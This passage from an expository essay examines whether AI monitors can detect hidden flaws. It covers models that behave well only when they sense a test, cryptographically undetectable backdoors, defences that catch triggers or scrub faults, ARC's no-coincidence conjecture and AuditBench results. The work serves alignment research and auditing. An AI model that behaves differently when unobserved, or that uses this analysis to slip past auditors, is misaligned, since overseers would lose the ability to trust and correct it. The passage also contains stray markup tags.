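
Here z is whatever sign of a test is available to the model, and π is the model's policy, which gives the probability of each action. The evaluator's part of the formula is the same for both models, and by assumption the policies are the same in every situation the test can reach. Every transcript is therefore equally probable with either model, so a verdict based on transcripts will be "flawed" equally often for both. The advantage is zero, even if the tests are repeated.

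The proof is short because it assumes that two such models exist, which leaves little to prove. It doesn't require that models notice tests, since any two models that differ only outside the tested situations would do. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that the existence of such models follows directly from finite testing and calls the theorem conditional, not universal. Noticing tests matters because it can hide a fault from an auditor permanently. A large enough sample would eventually reveal a fault that struck at random, but if every test has guardrails, no number of tests will reveal a fault that appears only without them. The assumptions aren't far-fetched, since Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to behave this way with ordinary fine-tuning.

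The paper's other mathematical result is more useful to someone who designs tests. Let I be the information that a model's observations give it about whether it is in a test, measured in nats (units based on natural logarithms). Then the probability of any kind of action can differ between tests and real use by at most

√(2 × I).

Suppose the only clue lets a model guess correctly 60 per cent of the time whether it is being tested. The mutual information I between the clue and the setting is then about 0.020 nats, so cheating can be at most 20 percentage points more common in real use than in tests. If the clue is right 95 per cent of the time, the limit is 99 points, which rules out almost nothing. Realistic tests therefore meaningfully constrain the conditional agent, but they constrain rare disasters much less, because a difference of 0.1 points still amounts to 1,000 bad runs in a million.

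None of this applies to a monitor that has the weights. The robust and conditional agents must differ internally, since they would act differently on a bridge without guardrails. Premise 4 concerns whether anyone can find that difference and interpret it correctly.

### What a monitor can find in feasible time

A monitor with the weights and unlimited time could run the model on every possible input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens, so no real monitor can do this. A real monitor needs a shortcut that uses the network's structure, and premise 4 holds only if one always exists.

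*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proves that no algorithm, even with unlimited time, can decide for every idealised system with no size limit whether a given node is ever active. Real networks are finite, so this theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some real kinds of model can be deliberately altered so that no one can tell them from clean ones in feasible time, even with full access to them. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions.

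Such a monitor cannot detect the alteration from any heatmap, feature list or circuit it computes from the weights either, because that would mean finding the alteration from the weights. Premise 4 is therefore false, and so is the conclusion that every flaw is detectable at some level. Only a much weaker claim about monitors with unlimited time remains.

For monitors with full access, the theorem covers only particular training methods that are much simpler than those behind large language models, and the paper leaves open how far it extends. The theorem also depends on the unproven assumption that certain mathematical problems, such as some about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), have no fast solution. A fast solution to these problems would remove the guarantee, but breaking some other cryptographic system wouldn't, unless the same attack also solved them.

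### Catching a trigger when it arrives

The theorem concerns a monitor that inspects a model before any particular input arrives. An overseer may have an easier task later, when they only have to decide whether to trust the model's answer to one input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this later task as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. A backdoor here is a change that makes a model behave differently on certain secret inputs, called triggers.

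1. The attacker chooses the kind of inputs the model will receive and an original model f from some class of possible models.
2. Chance picks one input x* as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses an altered model f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

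The defender sees the model's full description and can get examples of its answers. The trigger must be chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, they could make the original and altered models look like each other with their roles swapped, and defence would be impossible.

With unlimited time, the defender's chances depend almost entirely on how flexible the class of models is. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the class can give every possible combination of yes and no answers. The best achievable success rate is

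max(½, 1 − c × VC dimension × ε),

where c stays between two fixed constants. Defence works well when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

The defender labels a modest random sample of inputs with the suspect model's answers, trains a fresh model on them, and runs the fresh model on the new input. It repeats this many times and raises an alarm if most of the fresh models give a different answer from the suspect model.

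For example, suppose the altered model differs from the original on one input in 10,000, and the defender takes samples of about 2,000. Roughly 82 per cent of these samples contain no altered answers, so most of the fresh models learn from clean data. If the class has a VC dimension of 10, each of these models is wrong about a random new input at most 0.5 per cent of the time, and by Christiano and colleagues' calculation the vote succeeds in about 98.5 per cent of games. If the VC dimension is 5,000, 2,000 examples are too few to guarantee anything. The fresh models would learn more from larger samples, but those samples would also contain more altered answers.

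This general method takes far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast version exists for every class of models that a fast algorithm can learn from examples, and for some classes that are hard to learn. They also prove, again under cryptographic assumptions, that no fast defence works for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits. Since a large neural network can implement such circuits, no fast defence can work for every network.

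Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, have an even simpler defence that involves no learning. The defender counts the questions on the new input's path through the tree and raises an alarm if there are too many. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching an endpoint 30 or more questions deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a long series of questions to single them out, so an input that triggers it also raises the alarm.

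Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic when it depends on how the model computes a particular answer. Such a defence resembles watching for an unusual circuit. It is the kind they would most like to have for neural networks, but they have few examples of it. They describe a small logical formula in which the trigger causes no unusual pattern at any single gate, so a monitor that checks components one by one would miss the trigger.

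### Removing a fault without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) aim to remove flaws without first detecting them. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Suppose a model should always answer with three times its input, and it does so for almost every input, but someone has tampered with its answer for 10. The defender splits 10 at random into two numbers, say 4 and 6, and asks the model about those instead. The answers are 12 and 18, which add up to 30, the correct answer for 10. The defender repeats this with other splits and combines the results, without ever learning whether the model's own answer for 10 was wrong.

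The method works because the correct answers follow a known pattern that ties each input to many others. The paper proves that versions of it work for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial, and for a class of yes-or-no tasks that includes shallow decision trees. Some versions repair one answer at a time, while others produce a whole clean model. None of them uses the weights or relies on assumptions about the suspect model that the defender can't check. They guarantee essentially the same result whether or not someone tampered with the model.

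An older defence, randomised smoothing, adds noise to the input and combines the model's answers to many nearby inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker can defeat it by corrupting all of those answers. Their method instead queries the model on inputs that are spread out, so that each one looks like an ordinary random input on its own. An attacker can't corrupt the answers to all such inputs without ruining the model's accuracy.

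| | Catching a trigger on arrival | Removing a fault without finding it |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the trigger | Chance | The attacker |
| Who picks the task | The attacker | Nature |
| What the defender can see | The full model | Only the model's answers |
| Examples with correct answers | None | Needed by some versions |
| Result | An alarm or none | A clean answer or a clean model |
| Main requirement | A class of models that is easy to learn or has a telltale structure | Correct answers that follow a known pattern |

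The last requirement is a serious obstacle for language models because nobody knows a formula for computing the right reply to one request from the right replies to randomly chosen others. Goldwasser and colleagues have shown that an undetectable flaw can sometimes be remedied, and they call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

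Even if some models can hide their faults, anything remarkable about a model might still have an explanation in its structure. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a similar principle for mathematics, that if an outrageous coincidence seems to occur, there is a reason for it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which researches the theory of AI alignment, published *A computational no-coincidence principle* in 2025. The paper turns Gowers's principle into a precise conjecture about circuits.

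The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which never send two different inputs to the same output. Let C be such a circuit, with 3n bits of input and 3n bits of output. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture says that there is an algorithm V, running in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size), that receives C and a string of advice π, such that:

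- for every C with the property P(C), there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V(C, π) = 1;
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits C, there is no such π.

P(C) would be an outrageous coincidence if the circuit scrambled its inputs at random. When n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,000 such outputs, and the probability of getting none is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴, less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into ones. The conjecture is that there is always some such reason, and that a fast checker can recognize it when given a short piece of advice.

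A trained network is also remarkable in this sense, because its error is far lower than a random network's. ARC wants explanations of that success that are complete enough to show when the network produced a particular answer in an abnormal way. Computers would use these explanations, and ARC doesn't assume that people could understand them.

The conjecture would help premise 4 less than it may seem to. Even if it is true and suitable advice exists, we might not be able to find it in reasonable time. The checker may also accept some circuits that don't have the property. The conjecture covers only one property of one kind of circuit, so a proof wouldn't automatically apply to neural networks.

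The conjecture appears to be neither proved nor refuted so far. If the 99 per cent were 100, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a statement in complexity theory that most experts, including ARC, believe to be false. In the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC explains that the weaker version lets the checker reject most circuits simply because they look random. ARC also reports that many theoretical computer scientists think even this version is false, and that ARC, which formulated the conjecture in 2023, had not worked on it directly for some time. ARC did prove a similar statement about counting triangles in networks of points, but considers that setting too simple to be informative. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, in which case the lack of a proof is little evidence against it.

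A later paper, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, shows that, with an extra assumption, a weak form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones. The claim that P(C) is so improbable relies on a separate conjecture that deep random reversible circuits are practically indistinguishable from random scrambling. *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes* (2026) reports that this separate conjecture is still wide open, although researchers recently refuted one formulation of it. The refutation probably matters little here, because ARC needs only the conjecture's weak consequence that very few random circuits have the property P(C).

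The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has said that it might give up the belief that networks are explainable in its sense if its conjecture were refuted. In the more recent *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of its researchers still treats the no-coincidence principle as central, but writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case. Nobody has yet turned the idea of spotting abnormal answers into a precise mathematical claim, and that work is mostly on hold.

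### Flaws that arise in ordinary training

The theorems about undetectable changes all involve an attacker who hides something on purpose. Ordinary training has no attacker, and its flaws come from the data, the design of the network and the goals that developers reward. No theorem establishes whether ordinary training hides flaws as thoroughly as cryptography can.

Christiano and colleagues discuss the gap because they worry most about a flaw of the second kind, in which a model learns to cooperate only when it sees signs of training. They think training is unlikely to produce anything like their cryptographic construction. They find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense, simply because its computation is tangled.

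The differences between the two kinds of flaw help an overseer in some ways and hinder it in others. A developer who trained the model has the training data and can save copies of the network during training, whereas a buyer who suspects the seller may have no reliable evidence except the finished weights. Christiano and colleagues think that access to the whole training process might be enough to detect a trigger despite any obfuscation. ARC's current plan depends on this. ARC wants to record new structure as training adds it to the weights, because it accepts that analysing deliberately obfuscated weights afterwards would be hopeless in the worst case.

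But the defence that trains fresh models may fail on ordinary flaws. Suppose the hospital group tries it on the pneumonia classifier that relies on the clinic's tag. Tagged films make up 2 per cent of the data, so a sample of 2,000 contains about 40 of them, each labelled "pneumonia". The fresh models learn the same shortcut, so their predictions match the flawed model's. The method catches exceptions that normal training wouldn't reproduce, and a flaw that came from normal training may not be one. Christiano and colleagues raise the same objection for models that behave well only in training.

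Researchers have made some progress on cases that don't involve an attacker. ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of network from its weights, more efficiently than running the network on random inputs. The long-term aim is to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic before it has ever done so. For now, the guarantee holds only on average over networks with random weights, so it doesn't cover trained networks, whose weights aren't random.

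Every documented flaw in a real model is one that somebody found, so we can't use these cases to estimate how many flaws remain hidden after ordinary training. Developers can also unintentionally make flaws harder to detect by training a model against a monitor's readings. Tests with planted flaws can measure how many are missed. In AuditBench, even the best tool often failed to reveal the hidden behaviour, although the models had no cryptographic protection. As far as anyone knows, a better search could have found the flaws that the auditing agents missed.
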